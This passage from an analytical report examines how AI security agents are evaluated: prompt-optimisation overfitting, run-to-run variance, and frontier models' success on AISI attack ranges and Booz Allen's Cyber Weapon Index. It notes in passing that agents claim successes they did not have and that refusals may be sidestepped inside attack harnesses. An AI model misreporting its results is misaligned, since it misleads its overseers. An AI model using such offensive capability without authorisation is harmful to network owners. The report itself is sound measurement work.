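| Table descriptions and map | 66 | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| Table descriptions and example queries | 67 | 72 | 72 | 76 |
| All three | 69 | 74 | 76 | 78 |

Sola's headline result is that context improved correctness by 34%. This is the relative gain for Opus, whose score rose 20 points, from 58 to 78 out of 100. Sonnet improved by 43% in relative terms, and the other two models by 28%. With full context, the agent also needed about 70% fewer exploratory queries because it spent less time guessing where the data was.

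Sola Security's *Cross-platform ISPM benchmark* (2026), the company's summary for customers, says that Opus gave a complete and correct answer 78% of the time. This misreads the score, which includes half credit for partly correct answers. Yavin and colleagues' detailed results show that Opus answered 60% of the questions fully and another 36% partly. It reached the right overall verdict on 94%, so it was much better at recognising that a problem existed than at listing everything involved. Clients of an identity assessment need the full list, because if five former employees still have access and the report names only three, the other two accounts will stay open.

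Sola Security also overstates what its map contributed. *Security agents are only as good as the context they're provided with*, written by its chief executive, credits the map with the largest single improvement. But averaged over the four models, the table descriptions added 9 points. Adding example queries to those descriptions gained another 7, while adding the map instead gained only 4. For an agent that already had descriptions and examples, the map added between 2 and 4 points, and each of the 50 questions counts for 2. If only fully correct answers count, the map added about 6 points, still fewer than the 7 from the examples.

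The map is meant to help the agent connect the right tables, but three of the four models best matched the table connections in the reference queries when they had examples and no map. This fits Nickerson's decision to give the model queries that already work. The examples may have had an unfair advantage, though, because they came from Sola's own library and some may have closely resembled the test questions.

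### Does context matter more than the choice of model?

Sola Security concludes that the context an agent receives matters more than the model it uses. The totals seem to support this. Full help raised scores by 15 to 23 points compared with no help, while the best and worst models were only 5 points apart without help and 9 points apart with it.

The agent with no help did not know what tables existed, and few teams would deploy one like that, so an agent with the table descriptions is a more useful baseline. Compared with that baseline, the extra context added 7 to 12 points, about as much as the 9-point gap between the best and worst models. GPT-5.5 with all of Sola's context scored 69, and Opus with only the table descriptions scored 68. A team that already had the table descriptions could have gained about as much by changing models as by building the map and the library of examples.

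The results support Sola's claim better when only fully correct answers count. With full context, the four models answered 56% to 61% of the questions fully, so the choice of model made little difference, while the extra context raised those figures by 6 to 14 points. GPT-5.5's score with full context is also uncertain, because Yavin and colleagues give it as 69 in one table and 74 in another, and the percentages in the second table fit 43 questions instead of 50. If 74 is right, the gap between the best and worst models is 4 points, not 9.

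The larger problem is that the researchers varied the context from almost nothing to everything Sola had, but tested only four models, all strong and similar in ability. Suppose they had included a small model that scored 20 without context and 40 with it. Context would still have added about 20 points, but the choice of model would have made a difference of nearly 40. The experiment cannot rule this out, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that a team already using a leading model may gain more from better data than from switching to another leading model.

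Evidence from penetration testing suggests that the wider claim would be wrong. As the previous sections described, the worst of five older systems performed slightly better than the best once it was given a newer model, and Include Security's script found far more with one model than with another. Those tasks differ from answering questions about accounts, but they show that the model can have a large effect when teams choose from a wider range of models.

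Sola Security responds to the charge of bias by saying that the map's effect is part of what it set out to measure, and that the conclusion holds whichever vendor supplies the context. The first point is fair, and the company has published its questions so that others can use them. The second goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment used only one company's map, agent and data. Using Sonnet as both a judge and one of the models tested is a smaller concern because, although it might have favoured Sonnet over its rivals, the same two judges marked every level of context.

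The questions were also simpler than many attack paths. Half of them required the agent to follow at most one link between tables, and only three required a chain of three or more. The map might help more on longer chains, where a model has more chances to make a wrong connection. But once the connections are in a graph, ordinary search can follow a chain of ten links as reliably as a chain of two, so a team would have less reason to have the model follow them.

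## How does a team know that a change to its tool helped?

When SpecterOps redesigned its BloodHound connector, Nickerson counted the tokens the redesign saved but not how often the connector's answers were right. Many changes to these tools get even less checking. Someone sees the agent make a mistake, adds a line to its instructions and runs it again. Chester (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Security Agents*, complains that most people rely only on "vibes" to judge whether the new line helped. The agent might have done better on the second attempt without it.

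### The same tool on different days

Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that 11 of the company's security specialists spent more than 500 hours over a month testing Anthropic's model. Given the same prompt, the model reported different numbers of issues and ranked their severity differently, with as much as 30% variation between runs. Tenable doesn't give the counts or explain how it calculated the 30%. It also has a reason to emphasize the variation, because it sells conventional scanners, which produce the same output every time. But Tenable has also announced that it will add Mythos 5 to its own product, and researchers with nothing to sell have found similar variation between runs.

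Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four small or older models each attempt the same penetration test 100 times, using the same prompt, on a practice server with three weak services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got into all three services in 85 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in its 100 attempts. A team that ran GPT-4o-mini once, made a change that had no effect and ran it again would see a failure followed by a success about a quarter of the time.

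Stronger models' results also vary between attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Anthropic's service was overloaded during Erdem's tests, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. An earlier draft of the paper counted the failed requests as safety refusals. A team that had edited its prompt that day could easily have blamed the edit for the failures.

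Most of the variation between runs, though, comes from the way agents work. A model usually picks each word partly at random, and an early choice affects everything after it. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a run contains L decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, then two runs match throughout with a probability of at most κ^L. With 200 decisions that are each 99% repeatable, that limit is about 13%. Teams can make each decision more repeatable by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness. Removing decisions altogether helps more, for example by letting ordinary code choose which files to examine.

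The same agent can score differently each time it is tested. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran each agent on the whole set ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The variation was no smaller at temperature 0, the lowest setting. An agent whose score rises from 31% to 33% after a change may therefore not have improved.

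Repeated runs can also mislead a team that just adds up the findings. According to Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), each pass over the same code turns up about half as many new issues as the pass before. If the first pass finds 40, the second will find about 20 more. A team that edited its prompt between the two passes might credit the edit with 20 bugs that the old prompt would also have found. Tenable stops after three passes because it reasons that these find nearly seven-eighths of all the flaws. That fraction applies only to flaws the tool can find, because the calculation leaves out any that the model always misses.

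### Rewriting a prompt by trial and error

Chester, who works at SpecterOps, wanted better evidence than impressions and tried GEPA as part of the company's GhostWorks programme. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. GEPA starts with one prompt and runs the agent on a few training tasks. A model then reads the run records, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA also tests it on separate validation tasks and adds it to a pool of prompts.

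GEPA then picks a prompt to rewrite from those in the pool that hold the best score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on several. A prompt that does badly on average but very well on one kind of task therefore stays in use. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. On six benchmarks, none about security, Agrawal and colleagues raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53 to 65 on test tasks that GEPA had not used.

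Chester applied GEPA to an agent that solves web-security puzzles by finding a hidden piece of text and submitting it. There were ten puzzles, seven for training and three for validation. GPT-5.5-Cyber both solved the puzzles and rewrote the prompt, with a limit of 250 scored runs. An unsolved puzzle scored 0. A solved one scored

0.25 × (1 − seconds/600) + 0.75 × (1 − turns/50)

where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. For example, an agent that solves a puzzle in 180 seconds and 35 turns gets 0.70 for time and 0.30 for turns. Its score is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40. An agent that needs only 60 seconds and 12 turns scores 0.80.

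| Validation puzzle | Original prompt | Prompt GEPA chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.918 |
| Mean | 0.865 | 0.891 |

The mean gain is about 0.03. One turn is worth 0.015, so the new prompt saved the equivalent of less than two turns per puzzle. The agent had already solved all three puzzles with the original prompt, so the test could only show whether the agent became faster, not whether it could solve anything new.

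Each of these scores comes from a single run, and GEPA chose the winning prompt for its scores on the same three puzzles. Chester's results include 22 rewritten prompts, 17 of which averaged lower than the original. With that many candidates, the best one could outscore the original by chance, even if it is no better.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for this effect. Suppose that none of the new prompts is really better than the original. The best of them will still appear to gain about

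(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where k is the number of prompts tried, n is the number of tasks, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old scores. In Chester's test, k is 22, n is 3 and σ is about 0.03, which gives an expected gain of about 0.04 from luck alone. The measured gain was smaller than that. Three tasks are too few to estimate σ well, and the rewrites were not independent of one another, so this is only a rough check. But it leaves little reason to believe that the new prompt is better.

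Giummarra and colleagues saw the same thing with SkillOpt, an optimiser similar to GEPA. It tried 20 changes on 50 maths problems and gained 6.0 points, about what they would expect from luck, but the gain on new problems was only 0.4 points. GEPA also gained 6.0 points in their maths test, but it tried only three prompts on 100 problems. Luck would usually produce a smaller gain than that, and GEPA's prompt also did better on new problems.

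Chester acknowledges another weakness, that the new prompt contained details of particular puzzles. Chester attributes this to the "absolutely tiny" set of puzzles and thinks these details probably account for some of the gain. This is possible, but GEPA normally gives its rewriting model only the training runs, so the details should come from the seven training puzzles, not the three that produced the scores.

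A larger experiment also suggests that selection may matter more than memorisation. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. Their budget of 240 runs was close to Chester's, but they had 24 validation tasks and another 500 that GEPA never saw. The score rose by 0.20 on the validation tasks and by 0.08 on the unseen ones. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised answers, yet these did not raise the score even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to choosing a winner from a small, noisy sample. The gain of 0.08 on unseen tasks also shows that GEPA can work on a budget like Chester's. A prompt they wrote by hand, using what GEPA had discovered, achieved most of the same gain.

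Chester was explaining how the method works and did not claim to have proved that the new prompt was better.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether the new prompt is better, SpecterOps would need puzzles that GEPA has not used for training or for choosing the winning prompt. These should also differ in kind from the old ones. Lumer and colleagues split their questions by whole topics, so that no question in the final test shared a source article with a training question. In security testing, two puzzles built around the same flaw are probably too similar for one to be used in training and the other in the final test.

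SpecterOps would also need to run both prompts many times. Suppose the old prompt solves half of the puzzles and the new one solves 60%. By the standard formula, a team needs nearly 400 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new prompt solves 80%, fewer than 40 runs of each are enough. *PentestChain* (2026), which aims to detect differences of 10 points in penetration testing, requires at least ten runs of each configuration. Ten runs would be enough with about forty targets, but not with three.

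As improvements get smaller, measuring them soon takes too many runs to be practical. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of their full 500-task set, and a gain of 1 point takes about 36. A small team is better off looking for large effects and accepting that it cannot measure smaller ones.

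A team also needs to run GEPA more than once, because its search makes random choices. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports test scores that moved by several points when only the random seed changed. Some apparently severe failures largely disappeared when the researchers ran the same settings again.

A small difference in scores is weak evidence of overfitting. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) compared the optimiser GEPA with one made by their own company, RELAI. GEPA raised an agent's success rate from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks it had practised. Once they added new tasks, GEPA's agent scored 54.5% and the unoptimised agent scored 56.8%, and they concluded that GEPA had overfitted. However, the percentages fit a set of 22 tasks tried twice each, which would make the difference one run out of 44. The scores therefore barely support the conclusion,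 though it may still be right, because Wang and colleagues also found details of the practice tasks in GEPA's prompt.

Each run should start without data from earlier runs. In Erdem's test, a scanning program saved its results between runs, and 398 of the 400 runs could reuse them. Erdem estimates that this saved at most 30 seconds in a run. Answers left over from an earlier attempt could matter more if the agent found them. Chester's final prompt includes an instruction not to read such leftovers, which suggests that some may have been available.

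The team should give both versions the same budget, since an agent that finds more may only have worked for longer. Costs can vary widely between runs. In June 2026, one Tenable engineer made 71 runs for a total of $41,718. Half cost about $47 or less, but the most expensive cost over $9,000. If a new version of a tool finds ten more bugs at twice the price, the team should compare it with two passes of the old version. Chester's formula rewards speed but does not include the cost of tokens, so a higher bill would not have shown up in the score. This matters because GEPA's prompt is many times longer than the original, and the agent normally sends it to the model at every turn.

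### Counting only what is real

A great strength of Chester's test was that a program could check whether each answer gave the correct hidden text. On a client's network, an agent's reports may not be real flaws, and a change that doubles the number of reports may only add false positives. Tenable found Mythos Preview's raw output so noisy that it now requires a reproducible demonstration before a finding reaches a person. A comparison of two versions should count the findings that pass such a validator, and the validator must be the same for both. Otherwise, a more lenient validator could make it look as if the agent had improved.

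Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, show in *From Controlled to the Wild* how to test whether a change helped when a target has many flaws. Experts listed 108 flaws in three practice applications, and a model matched each agent's reports to the list. Each flaw counted once, however often the agent reported it. Experts periodically review reports that match nothing, because an agent may have found a real flaw that is missing from the list. When the list grows, a team has to score the old version of its tool again too.

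The same study found that the better tool can depend on how many times a team plans to run it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an open-source agent called Strix found nearly twice as many flaws over three runs as in an average single run, and it added few false reports. Another agent, PentAGI, used the same model but produced so many false reports over three runs that its combined score on one measure fell below its single-run average. A team that always runs its tool three times should therefore compare tools by their combined results over three runs.

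### Changing one part at a time

If a team changes the prompt, the model and the tools in the same week, it cannot tell which change made the difference. Chester avoided this by changing only the prompt. But testing parts separately has a limit, because some work only together. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) removed the parts of a security harness one by one and measured how much worse the agent became each time. The losses added up to far more than the total gain from the harness. For instance, telling the agent not to finish until a program confirms its fix helps only if the agent can reliably view and edit the code. If the team removes either part, it loses the benefit of both. Removing parts can therefore show which ones a tool needs, but not how much of the gain comes from each.

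Sometimes a supplier makes the change by releasing a new model. Tenable responds with a form of regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to see whether anything has become worse. Eric Doerr, Tenable's chief product officer, told CyberScoop that the company runs each new model through Hexa, its harness, and a collection of benchmarks to see whether the model is the same, better or worse, and where. Mitchell (2026), in *Tenable launches Hexa AI with Anthropic partnership*, reports that Tenable also sells Hexa AI to customers, so the company benefits from the idea that models are replaceable and the harness is not. The practice is still sensible because it keeps the harness fixed while the model changes.

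Doerr's question about where a model is worse matters because an average can improve while many individual results get worse. Lumer and colleagues' improved prompt raised the score on 287 of their 500 unseen tasks and lowered it on 147. A security team needs to know if its new model is better overall but no longer detects one kind of dangerous permission.

However, a team that rejects any change after a single new failure will reject almost every change. Suppose a tool has 20 regression tests and passes each one 80% of the time. Even if nobody changes the tool, it will fail at least one test in 99% of runs of the full set. The team has to repeat each test and compare the pass rates before and after the change. It also needs to keep some tests out of development, because engineers who spend a year adjusting a harness to do well on the same benchmarks are using their validation set to choose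 between versions, as GEPA did with Chester's three puzzles.

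## How far do frontier models get in test networks with little custom tooling?

Tenable tests different models in the same harness. Researchers who want to know how much a model can do without purpose-built software also test different models, but they use a much plainer harness.

Many of these researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network built for training or testing. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute had been adapting public puzzles in which a model looks for a hidden piece of text. It began building its own ranges because these puzzles were unrealistic, fairly simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a real defender would have.

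### An early attempt on Active Directory

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes an experiment with models from 2024 and early 2025. In their program, Cochise, a planner decides on a strategy and an executor turns each step into commands. The target was GOAD, the five-machine practice network that Deng and colleagues also used. As in an assumed-breach test, Cochise attacked from a computer already inside the network.

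The researchers tried five setups. Four used a single model (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3), and in the fifth OpenAI's o1 planned while GPT-4o carried out the steps. They counted the user accounts that the agent fully took over and noted promising leads. They repeated each setup until two runs in a row found no new accounts or leads. The most runs any setup needed was six, so they gave every setup six, each lasting up to two hours. This is a reasonable way to discover most of what an agent can do, but six runs are too few to measure how often it succeeds.

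The runs with o1 and GPT-4o cost $23 each on average, ranging from $9 to $36. The researchers asked whether small companies and charities that cannot afford human testers could use such a system instead.

Weak planning probably held Cochise back. In Deng and colleagues' tests, it took over only two machines even with the newer GPT-5, and better tools did not resolve most failures on GOAD. They classed Cochise as a specialised system, but it is a small program compared with Cloudflare's harness.

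Happe and Cito's 2026 report provides code, setup instructions and run logs so that others can repeat the experiment. It is not an independent replication, because the original researchers wrote it. Although Cochise is a small program, its actions are destructive enough that the network should be rebuilt after every run. The instructions also explain how to disconnect the attacking machine from the internet so that a model's commands cannot reach outside systems.

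### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is larger. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An agent has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. SpecterOps' sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in this research.

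*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of AISI's data, describes the agent program as a standard agent loop. The agent has the tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, and some extra security software. The program compresses the conversation when it grows too long, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

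With only ten runs per version, the rise from three completions to six could easily be luck. Two versions that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. There is stronger evidence of improvement from Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and could not finish the range, while the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

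AISI had also tested two open-weight models by July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on AISI's short, self-contained tasks, matching models only four months older.

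GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that one cannot tell from the results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or cannot sustain a long task. A harness that adds better records and planning might help an agent that has lost track of its work, but it is less likely to help one that does not know how to carry out the next attack.

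The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. The agent starts with network access, nobody is defending the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected to last for some time. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers, so an agent has to find a weakness its builders missed. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

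Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
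| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline is how long GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took, and that run cost about $50.

Luck is a much less likely explanation here than for the two versions of Mythos Preview. A model with a 78% success rate on Zero Energy would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably higher. SpecterOps joined OpenAI's partner network in the same month as the tests, but AISI ran them.

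AISI observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. This weakens one argument for purpose-built software, because a model that can make and fix its own tools needs less help with them. Someone else still needs to set limits on what the model may attack.

A configuration mistake made the range easier than AISI intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no passwords, but they started with more access to internal systems than they should have had, which effectively made the exercise an assumed-breach test. In its next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

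Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. A smaller network is easier to explore but offers fewer ways in, so the size could have helped or hindered the models. The models had no internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse hacking tasks, so a customer using the public version should not expect the same results.

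Thesis9 also reports AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling." That is reasonable for this range, since the models might do better with more time or different instructions. But they might do worse on a network with a security team, which could notice the attack and remove them.

### How large was the jump?

GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any of its runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. However, a range with a single final goal can exaggerate the difference between two models. If an agent must complete all ten stages of an attack, one that is 70% reliable at each stage will finish about 3% of the time, and one that is 97% reliable will finish about 74% of the time.

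Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared the same two models on many separate challenges and found a large but less absolute improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a private set of complete attack scenarios, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Another set, FrontierCyber, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

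| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for these models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. But neither model solved an elite challenge, so solving Zero Energy every time does not mean that a model can break into every target.

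An older assessment, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, shows how quickly such limits can change. On the company's hard private tasks, models scored close to zero until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better models, training data and harnesses, but its figures can't separate their effects because each point on its chart uses the models and harnesses current at the time. Irregular also warned that models struggled in open-ended environments and lost direction in long attacks. A year later, two models could solve Zero Energy without human help, even though it has no planted attack route and is more open-ended than most tests.

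### Nineteen models on 300 servers

A range takes months to build, so researchers comparing many models usually choose smaller targets. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known flaw that would let an attacker take control. Half the servers also ran one harmless program, and the other half ran three, so the agent had to work out which program was vulnerable.

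The researchers used a simple harness because they thought existing coding agents contained too much built-in guidance. They gave the model three common security tools and told it its role, its goal and the server's address, but not what the server was running. The harness kept the last three turns of the conversation in full and summarised everything earlier. A run ended when the agent gained control of the server or reached a preset limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each model had three tries at each server and needed to succeed only once.

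These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Servers with one harmless program | Servers with three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.0% | 10.7% |

With the same harness, results varied almost sixfold depending on the model. Among the 14 models with a score on LiveBench, a general test of AI models, that score's correlation with success was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. The models covered a wider range than the four strong ones in Sola's test, which supports the suspicion that Sola's result understated how much the model can matter.

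The middle of the ranking is less certain. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, beat GPT-5.2, but perhaps only because it suited this harness better, as Opus suited Include Security's script.

The best score, Gemini's 69.3%, is the share of servers it took over in at least one of three tries, so its success rate per attempt could have been as low as 23%. The researchers made the 300 servers from 30 flaws, placing each flaw on ten servers that differed only in the harmless programs around it. The extra harmless programs lowered the average score by less than three percentage points, so the study comes closer to testing 30 problems than 300.

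The models also didn't have to know how to exploit every flaw. One of their tools, Metasploit, contains a large library of ready-made attacks. Gemini used it to exploit a flaw that became public after Gemini's training data ended, so the expertise came from the people who wrote the tool. Luo and colleagues found that the strongest models failed mainly because the tools were inadequate or the models misused them, and less often because they reasoned badly. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that agents mostly fail short tasks for practical reasons. Taking over one server is a short task, and the study's tasks did not require the agents to go further into a network.

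### What a larger budget can replace

AISI tests models in an agent program, or harness, with standard tools and a way to compress long conversations, so its results reflect both the model and the harness. They are still good evidence about models, because AISI can give successive models much the same setup and compare how far they get. They are weaker evidence about harnesses, because AISI would have to keep the model fixed and change the harness to learn what a better one would add.

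In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal (2026) similarly found that newer models substantially improved a coding agent's penetration test results when the harness stayed the same. Dhakal therefore recommends that researchers report how a plain agent performs with the same model before they credit a gain to a more elaborate design.

A larger budget can also make up for a plain harness, because an agent with more tokens can recover from mistakes that a better harness might have prevented. AISI, for example, normally allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its short tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI says its token limit and simple agent program both make models look weaker than they are. On the ranges, it expects performance to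 keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

A team can also pay for more runs. If an agent finishes a range in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs finishes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The extra runs may be cheaper than months of engineering.

However, extra runs help only if the agent sometimes succeeds. At the prices AISI quotes, a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a team could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs won't help if DeepSeek gets stuck every time at a step it cannot complete.

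Giving an agent more tokens also doesn't help it hide an attack, and could make the attack easier to notice if the agent uses them on failed attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which did include defences, found that agents could get past some of them but left warning signs. The agents also varied widely between runs and struggled with long attacks after the initial break-in. These results date from June, before the Astra models, so the finding about long attacks may already be out of date.

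AISI tested several frontier models on a more realistic target, a copy of its own systems with the same detection software as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing, and different models had different strengths. The institute concludes that almost any recent model would be useful to defenders. This is encouraging for a team with no security harness, although finding every problem is much harder than finding some.

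The ranges do not measure that second ability, because an agent needs only one successful route. In the company with the forgotten calendar group, an agent could earn full marks by using one staff account to take over the administrator's account, without identifying the shared permission that the client needs to remove.

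## Can a purpose-built tool bring a weaker model level with a frontier model?

In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* ranked 18 AI models by how well they could attack a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. But the firm also announced that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when put into an attack harness. If this holds more widely, a security team without access to a frontier model could make up for it with engineering, and so could an attacker.

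### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index ranks models by the average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far the model gets through an attack on a live Active Directory network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued one command at a time, with no list of tools and no supporting software. Booz Allen ran the attack both with a stolen employee account, as in an assumed-breach test, and without one. It took the scores from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, which is a strength because agents often claim successes they have not had.

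These are the results for six of the models:

| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
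| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Booz Allen's main finding is that only one of the 18 models can carry out the full attack, yet its table lists four as having taken full control. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, noticed the same discrepancy in the next version of the ranking and used a second chart to explain it. The table seems to show the furthest stage each model ever reached, while the main finding counts only models that reliably complete the attack. Mythos took full control in every attempt with the stolen account and was the only model to succeed without it. Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 took full control only occasionally.

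Booz Allen gives much less evidence for the harness than for the ranking. It reports the harness result in one sentence, with no score, number of runs or description of the harness. For the main ranking, it says it repeated every test but not how many times.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet in the ranking, and describes the harness as closing a 67-point gap, from 13 to 80. This goes further than Booz Allen did. The firm discusses harnesses as a way to finish an attack on a network, and much of Sonnet's low index came from scoring 0 at finding flaws. If the harness raised Sonnet's attack score to Mythos's 86 but left its flaw-finding score at 0, Sonnet's index would be 43, enough for fourth place but well below 80.

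Refusals, as well as limited ability, may have held Sonnet back. It ranked below several models usually considered weaker, such as MiniMax-M3. Booz Allen warns that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another, and saw OpenAI's general model refuse a task that the security-tuned version performed. If Sonnet refused some steps when it worked alone, part of its improvement with the tool could have come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Booz Allen doesn't say whether this happened.

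The firm also released the index alongside a product it sells for disrupting autonomous attacks. Its conclusion that companies should worry about whole AI systems, including cheap models with good harnesses, makes the threat that product addresses look wider. The conclusion may be right, but one sentence is not enough to establish it.

The ranking soon changed. Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum, and Sanabria noted that, less than a week after the first release, GPT-6 Astra had become the second model to complete the attack reliably. In October, Booz Allen (2026) extended the index to 30 models, again without a harness. Claude Opus 5 came first, gaining full control in every attempt, with and without the stolen account. GPT-6.1 Sol came fourth, Ember-1 fifth and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash seventh. Three models now met the firm's standard for full autonomous capability. The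 best attack score by a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70 in about two months, so newer models were closing some of the gap without a harness.

### Was there a run without the harness?

To learn whether a harness can bring a weaker model level with a stronger one, researchers need to test both models with and without it. They need the runs without the harness to tell how much it contributed to the result.

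Cato Networks, the security company whose tests are described in the first section, reported only runs that used its own harness. According to CyberScoop, the agent started with an attacking computer, the target's public address and the credentials of an ordinary account, which the test assumed had been phished. It had to discover the network's layout and the more powerful accounts on its own. It still completed the attack in all six scenarios.

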